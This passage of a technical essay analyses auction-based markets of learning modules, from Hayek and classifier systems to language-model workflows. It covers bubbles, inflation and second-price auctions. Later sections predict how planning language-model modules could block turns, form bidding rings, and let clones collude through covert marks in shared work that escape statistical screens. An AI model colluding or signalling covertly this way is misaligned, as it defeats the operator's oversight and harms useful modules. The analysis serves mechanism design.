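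Baum and Durdanovic's learning curves also leave out some of the market's failures. New modules often spoiled a puzzle, so they scored only the puzzles during which none entered. This is reasonable if the operator stops new modules from entering before using the system, as Qi and colleagues later did, but the market earned less while it was still learning than the score suggests.

In Rush Hour, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 full puzzles across all its runs and at most nine in a single run, while genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, Hayek learned to solve 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns but only 40% of those scrambled with 30, and longer training did not help. Baum and Durdanovic attributed this limit to the length of the code that a single module would need for the next improvement, a problem that a fairer division of the reward would not have solved.

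### Breaking the rules on purpose

A better test of a safeguard is to remove it and leave everything else alone. Baum and Durdanovic did this for property rights by changing how Hayek chose the winner of each auction. The altered version drew the winner at random, with each module's chance proportional to its bid, instead of always choosing the highest bidder. Wilson had recommended such a draw for a simplified classifier system in 1994. With this change, Hayek never got beyond six-block puzzles and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

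The draw violates property rights because an owner can no longer refuse to sell. Suppose the owner of a turn bids 80 to keep it, and the only rival bids 20. The rival wins one time in five and pays 20 for a turn the owner valued at 80. A module that has put the task into a promising state may therefore lose it for very little, which makes improving the state less profitable.

However, a random draw also makes worse modules act more often, whoever receives the money. If the best module wins each turn 95% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of winning all 100 turns in a chain. Blocks World lets the program undo some mistakes, but a system that makes them constantly may fail on large puzzles even if the payments are fair. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the highest bidder matters, but it doesn't separate the effect on ownership from the effect on the quality of the moves.

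It also does not test Baum's explanation for why classifier systems failed, which was that several rules shared the reward. A direct test would keep Hayek's auction unchanged but divide each reward among, for instance, the last four modules to act. If parasites then multiplied and performance fell, shared rewards would be the likely cause. Baum and Durdanovic do not describe such a run.

Baum and Durdanovic did test conservation of money by deliberately breaking it, which provides evidence that Hayek's successes alone could not. In some runs new modules entered with money from outside the market, and more than once a bug in the code created money by accident. Each time, the modules came to exploit the new source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. This shows the danger of outside endowments in practice, although Baum and Durdanovic do not explain how the exploitation worked and give no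 figures. When they raised taxes so that money drained away too quickly, the market collapsed, leaving essentially random modules. These runs changed one rule at a time and support conservation more directly than the lottery supports ownership.

### An independent attempt

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt the last version of Hayek, which Baum and Durdanovic had reported could learn a general solution to Blocks World. They found it "rather difficult to reproduce" and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version gave each module one rule instead of several, fixed the reward at 100 whatever the size of the puzzle, and added another learning method to adjust the bids.

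Kwee and colleagues began by installing the five modules that Baum and Durdanovic had published as a complete solution. Under the market's rules, these five reliably solved larger and larger puzzles, reaching a height of 20 within 800 puzzles and 30 within 1,000. A set of useful modules could therefore work together under single ownership and pay one another. When they allowed births, with mutation still switched off, progress slowed considerably. They suspected the entry rule, which made each new module bid slightly more than its rivals, so that it always won an auction even if it was useless.

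When the market had to find its own modules, it typically reached a height of five and stopped. This seriously qualifies the original results, because a market whose success depends on delicate settings is less useful to anyone who wants to build another. It is at most weak evidence against single ownership, since the three changes, the entry rule or the difficulty of finding good code by mutation could have caused the failure. Kwee and colleagues did not run a version without the property rules.

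Their market did solve a different problem, a small maze with two positions that looked identical to the modules but required opposite moves. The modules could record one bit for later modules to read. After about 1,000 attempts, the market had learned to set the bit before reaching the ambiguous position. The number of modules, which had risen to 1,000 or more, fell to eight.

One of the eight did work that a better design would have avoided. The module that made the opening move north would act only if the bit was 1, though the bit was irrelevant to that move. When an attempt began with the bit at 0, another module had to set it to 1 first, and on one route a third module then set it back to 0. By then every winning bid had risen to 100, the full value of the reward. Each module paid 100 and received 100, apart from a small tax on computing, so a needless step cost almost nothing. Single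 ownership had prevented modules from sharing a reward they had not earned, but it put little pressure on the market to shorten its solution.

### What single ownership leaves open

Because one module owns everything during its turn, Hayek has no way to pay for simultaneous contributions. A module that detects a mistake while another is acting can earn money from it only by buying the next turn. Baum and Durdanovic imagined an economy in which modules sold information to one another, but wrote that they had not found a way to make it work. Holland's systems did allow several rules to contribute at once, but they also paid rules that were active without contributing.

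A module can also buy the turn and waste it. Suppose the best useful module bids 60 for the opening turn of each episode, and a do-nothing module, D, has 200 and bids 61. D wins, pays 61 to the house and takes no action. The state has not changed, so both modules make the same bids on the next turn. D wins again, but it now pays itself, so it loses nothing. It can keep doing this until time runs out, and no module earns a reward. In a market that lets modules bid more than they have, D's wealth falls as follows.

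| Episode | D's wealth before | D's wealth after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 139 |
| 2 | 139 | 78 |
| 3 | 78 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | −44 |

D blocks play for four episodes before it goes bankrupt. The published procedure of Qi and colleagues does not check what a bidder can afford, but after the bankruptcy the program would delete D and rerun the fourth task, so three episodes would be lost. Hayek caps each bid at the bidder's current wealth, so D blocks only two episodes. In the third, D pays 61 for the first turn and has 17 left, so it can bid only 17 for the next. The useful module buys that turn from D for 60, and the episode loses only one turn.

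With the cap in place, a blocker needs enough money left after paying for the opening turn to outbid its rivals again. Single ownership makes the blocker pay for the damage, but does not limit the damage to what the system can tolerate. A module with 6,100 could block 99 episodes with the same bid. It could do so unintentionally, if it grew rich on one kind of task and kept bidding high after the tasks changed and its actions no longer helped.

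The rule for deleting modules affects how long this lasts. Hayek deletes a module as soon as its wealth falls below its starting capital, so if that capital were 150, D would be deleted after one episode. Kwee and colleagues' version deletes modules that have been inactive for about 100 puzzles. D would count as active as long as it kept winning, so the count of inactive puzzles would start only once D could no longer afford to win.

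A module that could plan might obstruct the market much more cheaply. Suppose D buys a turn in the middle of an episode for 61, does nothing, and then declines to bid. The useful module still offers 60, so D loses only 1. Starting with 200, D could do this 140 times at the same prices before it had less than the 61 it needs to buy a turn. Each time would waste a turn, which matters when an episode allows only a few. If the next buyer paid more than 61, D would even make a profit, as in a speculative bubble.

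This second tactic is a prediction, and Hayek's own modules could not have used it deliberately. Apart from the cap, their bids depended only on the state of the task, so a module that bid 61 would bid 61 again if the state had not changed and it still had the money. A language model given a record showing that it has just had a turn could behave differently. Charging the current owner, as Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest, would make both tactics more expensive. The operator could also run the same task without D to measure its marginal contribution, and could take either measure without knowing why D failed to act.

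## Setting bids without inflation or speculation

Single ownership protects the reward only if a turn sells for roughly what it is worth. If the price is too low, a parasite can buy the last turn cheaply, and if it is too high, useful modules go broke. Inflation and speculation can each push prices too high without the other. Inflation occurs when more currency enters the market than leaves it, and speculation occurs when a module pays a high price only because it expects to resell at that price.

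### Too much currency, or too much faith in resale

Leaving aside the balances that disappear when the software deletes a module, the stock of currency changes over an episode as follows:

change in total currency = external reward + endowments − fees − opening payment

Suppose the environment pays 100 an episode, the opening module pays 20 to the house, ten modules each pay a holding fee of 5, and there are no births. The total currency then grows by 30 an episode, even if the modules get no better at the task. Whether bids also rise depends on how modules set them. If each module bids a share of its wealth, the extra currency raises bids until the opening payment is large enough to cancel the surplus. If bids are fixed, balances grow but prices don't change.

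A bubble can form without extra currency. Suppose a planner wakes at the start of an episode and after every verification, an executor wakes after the planner, and a verifier wakes after the executor. Each bids 60, none ever submits an answer, and the episode stops after 20 turns.

| | Turns bought | Turns sold | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7 | 7 | 420 | 420 | 0 |
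| Executor | 7 | 6 | 420 | 360 | −60 |
| Verifier | 6 | 6 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| House | none | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The modules make payments of 1,200 but earn no reward. Every buyer breaks even except the executor, which has nobody to sell the last turn to. A conserved currency does not prevent these payments, because each one transfers existing money. But it does make the loop lose 60 an episode, so an executor that starts with 100 goes broke in the second episode. New endowments could keep the loop going. For example, three newcomers joining every five episodes with 100 each would bring in 300, exactly what the loop loses in that time.

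Inflation and speculation also need different remedies. An operator can correct inflation by collecting more currency or paying out less, but a module that expects to receive 60 would still have the same reason to pay 60. Where modules cannot bid more than they hold, as in Hayek, the wealth of potential buyers limits how high a bubble can go, and inflation raises that limit.

### Bidding a share of wealth

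Holland's classifier systems tie each bid to the bidder's wealth. Suppose a module with wealth *W* always bids a share *c* of it, wins once an episode and receives an income *v* each time, from the next winner or from the environment. After each win,

*W* becomes *W* − *cW* + *v*

Its wealth stops changing when *cW* = *v*, which means *W* = *v*/*c*. At that point it bids exactly *v*, the value of the turn. With an income of 50 and a share of one tenth, it comes to rest at a wealth of 500. (The parasite that levelled off near 250 in the earlier example followed the same formula, with an income of 25.)

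Under this rule, the module's bid therefore reaches the right price without anybody estimating it, but only after its wealth has settled. Each win multiplies the distance between its wealth and the resting point by 1 − *c*. If the module receives a windfall of 300, it overbids as follows.

| Wins since the windfall | Wealth | Bid | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 80 | 30 |
| 1 | 770 | 77 | 27 |
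| 7 | 643 | 64 | 14 |
| 22 | 530 | 53 | 3 |

The module's overpayments eventually total 300, so it passes the whole windfall to its suppliers and returns to its resting point. The suppliers are now wealthier and overbid in turn, which moves the error back along the chain. In a market with a house, the money finally leaves through the opening payments.

A steady source of new currency raises bids permanently. If faulty accounting adds 5 to the module's income on every win, its bid settles at 55 instead of 50. In a chain of ten modules that all receive the extra 5, each passes back its own surplus plus the surplus from later modules, so the opening bid ends up 50 too high. Kwee and colleagues warn that Holland's scheme may suffer from inflation because it does not enforce conservation of credit, though they do not measure the effect.

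Tying bids to wealth also keeps out good newcomers. A new module that could earn 70 from the same position should beat the incumbent's bid of 50. But if it enters with 100 and bids a tenth of its wealth, it bids 10 and loses. It would need more than 500 to win. Kwee and colleagues count Hayek's separation of bids from wealth among the reasons Hayek was more stable than the original bucket brigade.

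### Letting bids learn from income

A module can instead adjust its bid towards what it actually receives. If *y* is its income from a turn, counting both the reward and the next winner's bid, a simple rule is

*b* becomes *b* + α(*y* − *b*)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. With α at one half and a reward of 100, the final module's bid goes from 0 to 50, then 75, then 87.5. The module before it learns from those payments, and the value of the reward spreads backwards. The method that Kwee and colleagues added to Hayek, temporal-difference learning, belongs to this family. The bids in their maze, which settled at the value of the reward, are therefore a favourable result, but from a very small problem in which every successful route ended in the same reward.

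The loop of planner, executor and verifier has no reward to learn from. A module that pays 60 and receives 60 has no error, so its bid doesn't change. Only the last purchase, which brings in nothing, produces an error. If modules cannot tell which turn will be the last, they learn from an average income of 57, because one purchase in 20 brings in nothing. With α at 0.1, each purchase then lowers a module's bid by about half a percent on average, and the price takes about 140 purchases per module, or 21 episodes, to fall to 30. By then the modules would have lost roughly 900 in total, so three modules that started with 100 each would go broke long before then.

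Qi and colleagues rejected adaptive bids partly because, they say, Baum found that such bids can produce inflationary speculative bubbles. They cite his earlier work on Hayek but don't describe or reproduce data from any run in which this happened. Two other accounts of Hayek are more favourable. Baum listed "refinement of its price estimates" among the ways the 1996 version learned. Baum and Durdanovic reported that the 2000 version remained stable when hundreds of modules acted before a single reward arrived.

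In that later version, however, each module computed its bids from a formula that stayed fixed for the module's lifetime. Inaccurate formulas disappeared because their owners lost money or auctions. Hayek's stability therefore provides little evidence about modules that revise their bids from experience, and the maze is too small to settle the question. The loop shows how a bubble could arise, but there is little published support for Qi and colleagues' generalisation.

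Baum and Durdanovic plotted the average first and last winning bids of each episode alongside the reward, which helps to distinguish a learned price from a speculative one. The two bids separated as the market began to solve puzzles effectively, and they interpreted this as the system learning to estimate the value of states. In the loop, the first and last bids are both 60. But bids can also be equal without a bubble, as in the maze, where a start from which success was nearly certain was worth as much as the finish. Comparing the last winning bid with the reward that followed it is more informative. Both were 100 in the maze, while in the loop the last bid was 60 and the reward was zero.

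### Asking a language model for a bid

A language model can read the state of the task and choose a bid. Qi and colleagues tried this, along with wealth-proportional bids and a single constant bid for every module. They say their frozen bids worked best in practice but give no figures for the alternatives, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

A constant bid would do badly. If every module bids 20, the auction becomes a random draw among the eligible ones. Every module except the last pays 20 and receives 20, however good its work was, while the last keeps the reward minus 20. Holding fees would then bankrupt the planners and executors that made the reward possible.

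The meaning of a language model's bid depends on what the prompt asks. If the prompt shows recent prices and asks what the turn will sell for, 60 is a sensible answer when the last several buyers paid 60. Accurate forecasts would then sustain the bubble. An operator could instead ask for the probability that the episode will end in a correct answer, and multiply it by the reward. A module that answers 0.7 when the reward is 100 would bid 70. The operator can later compare that probability with how often such episodes succeeded, but cannot do this with a forecast of other modules' bids. Qi and colleagues do not report what information their bidding prompts contained, and this second design is a suggestion that their experiments do not test.

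A module that can plan also has an incentive to answer dishonestly if its answer sets the price. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, is one attempt to remove that incentive.

### Freezing the bid at entry

In *Economy of Minds*, a newcomer's bid is fixed at the highest competing bid plus a small premium, or at the premium alone if there is no competing bid. Neither a windfall nor an expected resale can change that bid afterwards. This removes the feedback from wealth to prices that makes Holland's rule overshoot.

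Prices in the whole market can still rise as newcomers enter. With a premium of 1, it takes 80 newcomers to raise bids in one situation from 20 to 100. If 100 is the true value, the next few newcomers bid above it. One that bids 105 loses 5 on each win. An endowment of 100 covers these losses for 20 wins, and the newcomer overpays its suppliers until the endowment runs out.

The rule bases a newcomer's first bid on rivals' bids, without estimating value. If the executor in the loop has a rival that bids 60, a newcomer enters at about 61, so it starts at the bubble's price. If the executor has no rival when it goes broke, its replacement enters at about 1. The planner, which paid 60 for its turn, then receives only 1, and the loop collapses.

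Under the published rule, the same collapse could happen in a useful chain. Suppose only one module can check calculations, and it goes broke after a run of bad luck. Its replacement may be just as good but will bid about 1, so the module that paid 50 to do the calculation will lose 49. The replacement grows rich but cannot raise its bid, so the price recovers only as newcomers outbid one another, each by a small premium. Qi and colleagues do not report such a crash, but it follows from their entry rule. An operator could avoid it by starting the replacement's bid near the position's last price.

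### A theorem about surviving bids

Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, selection brings frozen bids close to the value of the best module. Consider one situation that keeps recurring. Let *V* be the highest average income that any eligible module would get from winning there, counting the next winner's bid as well as any reward. Let β be the highest bid among the modules that go on winning there forever without being deleted, and let ε be the largest possible premium. Their Theorem 1 is that, with probability 1,

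*V* − ε ≤ β ≤ *V*

If the best module would earn 100 on average and the premium never exceeds 2, the highest surviving bid ends up between 98 and 100.

The upper limit holds because a module that bids more than its average income loses money over many wins and eventually goes broke. The lower limit holds because, if bids stay well below *V*, a good newcomer can enter at a profitable price and has some chance of surviving. With unlimited newcomers, one of them will survive.

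Bad luck removes many modules whose bids are sound. For example, a module that bids 50 and receives 100 in 60% of its wins, and nothing in the rest, gains 10 per winning bid on average. But if it starts with 100, it has a 44% chance of eventually going broke. Starting with 200 lowers that chance to about 20%.

The proof assumes that the situation recurs forever and that each module's income there is bounded and follows a fixed distribution. It also assumes that newcomers bid by the entry rule and that, whenever bids are too low, there is a continuing chance that a nearly optimal module will arrive. These conditions are hard to meet in a market of language models, where a situation may include everything that modules have written so far and the same text will rarely recur exactly. Training also stopped after 100 problems on MATH and 30 on the financial benchmark, far from the limit the theorem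 describes.

The theorem assumes stable income, but a module's income includes the next winner's bid, which rises as newcomers enter at the next step. The theorem fits best at the last turn, where income comes only from the environment. Earlier prices could then settle one at a time, working backwards, but only if each stays settled while the price before it adjusts.

Counting resale as income also means the theorem does not exclude bubbles. In the loop above, the planner and the verifier pay 60 and receive 60 on average, so they stay within the upper limit. Only the executor exceeds it, paying 60 for an average income of about 51. If newly endowed replacements kept absorbing the executor's losses, the other two could continue indefinitely.

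The upper limit can also fail when a module wins in several situations with the same fixed bid. Suppose it bids 80 and earns 100 on easy problems and 70 on hard ones. It overbids on every hard problem, but if both kinds are equally common, it gains 5 on average and survives. The proof covers only the gains and losses from one situation. Qi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that each bid is an average over the cases in which the module wins, and they call this approximation coarse.

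A planning module would most directly break the assumption of stable income. Its bid is frozen, but its wake-up check still decides whether it bids. It could buy a supplier's work for 60 in 50 consecutive episodes, so that a newcomer enters upstream at 59, and then stop buying. The newcomer's past income would then not predict its future income. A planner might do this to ruin a competitor, or because it noticed that the episode was about to end. If rich modules could influence the prompts of their offspring, they could also break the assumption about good entrants by producing children that never competed with them. Both are predictions, since Qi and colleagues did not test modules that plan in this way.

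Another of their theorems bounds the loss from inaccurate bids. If every bid is within an error *e* of the true value of letting that module act, the winner of each auction is at most 2*e* worse than the best available choice. Without discounting, the loss over ten turns is at most 20*e*. For a task worth 100, errors of 5 allow a loss of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Errors of 0.5 would limit the loss to 10. Theorem 1 does not guarantee bids this accurate, because it covers only the highest surviving bid and measures value by what the market pays.

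### Changing the fees and rewards

On MATH, Qi and colleagues tested a holding fee ten times as high and the two reward changes mentioned earlier, changing only one setting from the original each time.

| Setting | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Holding fee ten times larger | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| Reward one fifth as large | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Reward four times larger | 40.9% | 47.0% |

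Multiplying every bid, premium, endowment, fee and reward by four would only have changed the unit of account. Changing the reward alone changes its size relative to the other amounts. A larger reward raises the value of a turn, but newcomers still raise bids by the same small premium, so prices take longer to catch up and mediocre modules can easily stay solvent on the difference. A smaller reward may leave early bids above what the work now earns, which would bankrupt useful modules. The larger fee drains every balance faster, including those of modules waiting for a suitable task. These explanations fit the results, but confirming them would require data on bids and bankruptcies at each setting, as well as accuracy.

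All three changes lowered both measures, but the means fell by only 2.1 to 4.9 points, and the published comparison omits the number of runs and the spread between them. The original setting may also have an advantage if the experimenters chose it because it performed well.

In their main results, Qi and colleagues print 3.36 in brackets after the 57.0% but don't say what it measures. It is unlikely to be the standard deviation between runs, because the best run would then lie almost four standard deviations above the mean of 43.9%. It is also unclear what the mean averages over. For the science benchmark, they calculated the mean and best scores across checkpoints, which are versions of the population saved during training. If they did the same on MATH, the mean reflects how quickly the population improved as well as how good it became, and the table may not compare repeated runs.

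The best score can change easily even when the amounts of currency stay the same. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues presented the training problems from hardest to easiest, and final accuracy was about 47%, compared with about 57% in the usual order. That drop matches the fall in the best run after a tenfold fee or a fourfold reward.

Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether the differences are real. If runs at each setting had a standard deviation of 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point drop after the larger reward would require about 44 runs per setting. The same chance of detecting the 4.9-point drop after the smaller reward would require about 17.

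## Choosing an auction rule and preventing bid collusion

Hayek and *Economy of Minds* use first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Their modules can do little to exploit this rule, because a formula or a fixed number sets each bid. A module that chooses its own bids has a reason to bid less than a turn is worth to it. If it values the turn at 80, it gains nothing by bidding 80, but it can bid 76 and gain 4 if it expects no rival to go above 75. The best bid therefore depends on what rivals will bid, and a module that guesses wrong may lose the turn to a less useful one.

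### Why honest bids are safe in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder still wins but pays the runner-up's bid. The table shows what a module gains from each of three possible bids if it values a turn at 80.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 70 | Gain from bidding 80 | Gain from bidding 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
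| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 78 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A module that values a turn at 80 does at least as well by bidding 80 as by bidding any other amount, because its bid decides whether it wins but a rival's bid sets the price. Bidding lower can only lose it a profitable turn, and bidding higher can only make it win when the price is above 80. It doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids.

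*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) treats this auction as a special case of a scheme in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Without the winner, the runner-up would have had a turn worth 75 to it, so the winner pays 75.

The argument assumes that a module maximises only its payoff from the current sale. A module that will meet the same rivals in the next episode may do better by deliberately losing now, if those rivals let it win later in return.

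### Adding clones so that value flows back

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that second-price auctions between modules can lead the system as a whole to good decisions. Earlier designers had argued for this kind of result, but Chang and colleagues knew of no proof of it for the bidding schemes of Holland, Schmidhuber or Baum. The 2020 proof starts from the bid each module should make, which is the total reward to expect if that module acts now and the best available module acts at every later turn. If all modules bid this amount, the highest bidder is always the best choice, and the auctions together produce the best possible policy for the task. If this amount is also what winning is worth to each module, then in a second-price auction each module's best strategy is to bid it, whatever the others do.

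Modules do not know this amount, so Chang and colleagues let the next auction supply it. Leaving out their discount for later rewards, the winner of a turn gains

reward + highest bid for the next turn − second-highest bid for this turn

A module's income now depends on how others will bid later, which weakens the result. Honest bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs, but it is no longer the best strategy regardless of what the others do. The market may have worse equilibria too. Chang and colleagues prove that if a task has a limited number of turns, honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

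The formula also breaks the rule that trading must not create currency, because the seller receives the next turn's highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. With bids of 80 and 75, the house has to add the missing 5. A coalition could exploit this difference, though the attack is an inference from the formula and nobody has reported it. Suppose module A holds a turn, its accomplice B bids 1,000, and the best outsider bids 75. B wins and pays 75, A receives 1,000, and the pair gains 925 from the house without doing any work.

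Chang and colleagues closed the gap with clones, which are second copies of modules that compete with the originals. Both copies value the turn equally, so if they bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. They argue that this protects the market against bubbles and poor equilibria. In their experiments, the version that worked best for both the whole system and individual modules was credit-conserving Vickrey, which gives the seller exactly what the buyer pays.

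That version conserves currency even without clones, but without them it loses value at each step back from the reward. Suppose the final reward is 100 and the runner-up at every turn values it at 20 less than the winner does. The last turn sells for 80. The module that acts just before it can therefore earn only 80, and the runner-up for that earlier turn values it at 60, so it sells for 60. The price falls to 40, then 20, and reaches zero five turns before the reward. Modules that act earlier than that can earn nothing, however useful they are. With an exact clone at each turn, every turn would sell for 100.

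| Rule | Two buyers who value the turn at 80 and 75 | One buyer who values it at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Buyer pays slightly over 75, and the seller receives it | Buyer pays almost nothing |
| Second-price, highest bid passed to the seller | Buyer pays 75, seller receives 80, house adds 5 | Buyer pays nothing, house pays the seller 80 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Buyer pays 75, and the seller receives it | Buyer pays nothing, seller receives nothing |

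A module that wins against its own clone pays everything the turn is worth to it, so it makes no profit. Holding fees would then bankrupt both copies, so the operator has to waive the fee or leave modules some margin. Each clone is also one more module that has to decide on every turn whether to bid.

### A test among language models

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without exact clones of modules. They object that no independent owner would copy its own module to eliminate its profit. This objection matters less inside a single system, where the operator can make the copies, but the experiments still show how much competition a chain of sales needs.

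Their modules run on language models with fixed weights. Each module has a small neural network that learns to estimate what a turn is worth after subtracting the cost of running the model. Under the two second-price rules, the experimenters made each module bid that estimate. Under the first-price rule, the network also learned what fraction of the estimate to bid. If a turn is worth 50, for example, a module that wins by bidding 90% of that value makes a profit of 5.

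The first test used simulated translators and no actual text. Each translator converted one language into another at a fixed cost, and completing a task paid $1. Going from French to English cost 50 cents directly but only 2 cents through Spanish. The market failed to settle on the cheaper route when there was only one translator for each pair of languages. The Spanish-to-English translator was the only buyer for a Spanish text, so it could take the text for almost nothing under either of the rules that conserve currency. The French-to-Spanish translator then could not recover its costs and went bankrupt. This left the translators before it with fewer buyers, so their prices fell too, and the failure spread back through the network. Passing the highest bid to the seller avoided this, but the house had to add about 88 cents to the sale of a single Spanish text.

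Adding rivals whose costs differed by up to half in either direction made the market work again, although with two translators per pair this depended on how they learned to bid. One method that worked lowered a module's bid after a win and raised it after a loss. A method that drew each bid at random around the estimated winning price did badly because it lost about half the auctions it should have won, often to worse rivals. Another method chose the bid with the highest expected profit, but it bid too low and lost, and each loss reinforced its existing estimates. With four translators per pair, all the methods succeeded.

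Gemp and colleagues then ran first-price markets on tasks with real text. In the News Market, two rival modules with different strategies search each of four collections of documents about invented corporate scandals, and another module writes the answer. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. The single agents in the table had the same step limit as the market.

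| Method | News Market success | Cost per task | HotpotQA success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents | 84.8% | 0.042 cents |
| Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.102 cents | 85.0% | 0.344 cents |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents | 91.2% | 1.677 cents |

In the News Market, the market scored 25 points higher than a single agent using the same model and came close to a model that cost ten times as much to run. On HotpotQA, the market cost eight times as much as the single small agent and was no more accurate. The bidding method also mattered a great deal. PPO, a general-purpose learning method, reached only 40.0% in the News Market and 58.0% on HotpotQA. Gemp and colleagues explain that PPO compared each profit with the average of earlier ones. They say that as competition grew and margins shrank, even winning bids earned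 less than that average, so PPO kept learning to bid less.

It is hard to say how much of the gain in the News Market came from the auctions. Before each auction, a separate language model reads everything gathered so far and rates every module's usefulness from 0 to 10, and the modules base their bids on these ratings. In the News Market, it is instructed to rate the answer-writing module at 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are in place. This assessor does much of what a central controller would do, and on HotpotQA it accounted for more than nine-tenths of the market's cost. The published comparison is with single agents, although the natural one would have been with a system that gives each turn to the highest-rated module without bidding.

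A test on olympiad-level mathematics problems comes closer. The auction decided whether to pay for another round of corrections or submit the answer. It scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a language model instructed to make the same decision, and both requested about one correction for every four problems. The difference in scores is statistically significant, but the auction's bidders had been trained for the task, while the language model had only been given a prompt.

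All these modules maximise the profit from one sale at a time. Gemp and colleagues list planning as a limitation and leave collusion to future work, so their results describe competition among modules that do not try to collude.

### A ring of two buyers

A bidding ring is a coalition of buyers who agree not to compete. Suppose an upstream module, U, pays 50 for a turn and does useful work on the task. Module X values the next turn at 80 and module Y at 75, and the highest bid from outside the ring would be 10. The auction is second-price and conserves currency. X wins either way, but pays 75 if Y competes and 10 if Y stays out.

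| | Gain under competition | Gain with the ring |
|---|---|---|
| U | 25 | −40 |
| X | 5 | 70 |
| Y | 0 | 0, before any share from X |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The same module acts in both cases and the results are equally good, so an operator who watches only results sees nothing wrong at first. But if U starts with 100, its balance falls to 60, then 20, then −20, and it goes bankrupt in the third episode. By then X has gained 210, compared with 15 under competition. Once U is gone, the next turn may no longer be worth 80 to any module, and the ring has destroyed its own source of income.

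A ring that plans ahead would avoid this. Y could bid 55 instead of staying out, so that X pays 55. U then gains 5 per episode, which may cover its holding fee, and X gains 25. After nine episodes X has earned 225, more than the greedier ring ever took, and U is still working. The bids now look like those of an ordinary auction with a slightly weaker runner-up, so statistical screens would have more trouble detecting this ring.

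The translation experiment shows what a complete ring would do to a market. If every capable buyer joins, the seller effectively faces a single buyer. Gemp and colleagues observed that with only one buyer, upstream modules went bankrupt in turn until nothing worked. No intent was needed, because a module that lowers its bid after every win will lower the price to almost nothing if its rivals disappear.

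The auction rule affects how stable a ring is. Under the second-price rule, Y cannot profit by breaking the agreement. To win the turn it must bid more than 80, and it would then pay 80 for something it values at 75. Under the first-price rule, X would bid about 11, just enough to beat the outsider. Y could then bid 12, take the turn and gain 63. X can prevent this only by bidding more, which gives up part of the ring's profit, or by making Y expect a future reward or punishment. In this example, the property that lets modules bid honestly without studying their rivals also makes a second-price ring more stable. This is a reason to prefer first-price auctions if modules may collude, even though modules bid less honestly in them.

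Y will collude only if it also gains. In most internal markets a module can receive currency only by winning a reward or selling a turn, so X cannot send Y a share. The two could alternate, with X taking the turn in odd-numbered episodes and Y in even-numbered ones. Y then gains 65 every other episode, and the system loses 5 whenever the less suitable module acts. Alternatively, X could later overpay Y for a worthless turn.

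Two changes to the rules would limit the damage. One is to let the seller bid for its own turn, as owners can in Hayek. If U bids 50, X has to pay at least 50 and U no longer loses. But if X refuses to go above 50, U is left with a turn it may be unable to use. The other change is a reserve price, below which the operator will not sell. It could follow recent prices, so that a turn that usually sells for 75 could not sell for 10. But sometimes a turn sells for 10 because the previous module did bad work. A reserve price would then either overpay that module or leave the turn unsold. The operator could tell which sales to protect only if it already knew what the work was worth.

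*Economy of Minds* freezes bids, so X could not lower its bid of 80 there, but it could still decline to bid. If X and Y both declined when a newcomer first competed for this turn, the newcomer's bid would freeze at about 11, just above the outsider's. The newcomer would then keep buying U's work for 11 as long as X and Y kept declining. Selection alone is unlikely to produce such a ring, because a module that declines earns nothing and still pays the holding fee. A ring would need some way to pay the modules that stay out, and probably some planning.

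### Clones as partners in a ring

Clones, which are supposed to keep the price at its full value, may also be the modules most able to collude. This is an inference that Chang and colleagues did not test. Suppose X competes with an exact copy of itself, X′. If both bid 80, the winner pays 80 and neither gains anything. If X′ stays out, X pays 10 and gains 70. Clones therefore give up nothing by forming a ring, whereas X gave up a profit of 5 in its ring with Y.

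Modules may not need to communicate to collude. Two modules with the same prompt and language model are likely to reason alike, so each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. They do need something that tells them apart, or both would stay out of the same auctions. An identification number is enough, for example if the module with the lower number bids in odd-numbered episodes. An operator could hide these numbers and the auction history, but the modules could still leave marks in the shared work. In Kwee and colleagues' maze, a single bit was enough for modules to pass on information.

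Competitors that differ from one another, like those in Gemp and colleagues' experiments, should find it harder to predict each other. They also keep the price below full value, because the runner-up bids less than the winner. The operator must therefore choose between a small, known loss at every sale and the risk of a much larger loss if clones collude.

Shared earnings could create similar risks. A parent in Hayek receives about a tenth of its child's profits, so if the parent does not bid and the child therefore buys a turn for 65 less, the parent gains about 6.5. Hayek's modules could not plan for this, but a language model might, so an operator may want to keep parents and children from bidding for the same turns.

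### Which coalitions go bankrupt

Qi and colleagues give a mathematical account of collusion in an appendix. Payments between members cancel, as in the closed groups described earlier, and what remains is each coalition's trade with everyone else:

change in coalition wealth = rewards that members win + payments from outsiders who buy turns from members − payments to outsiders for turns that members buy − opening payments to the house

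Holding fees come off this as well. (The formula leaves out the endowments of newborn members, which the endowment loophole exploits.)

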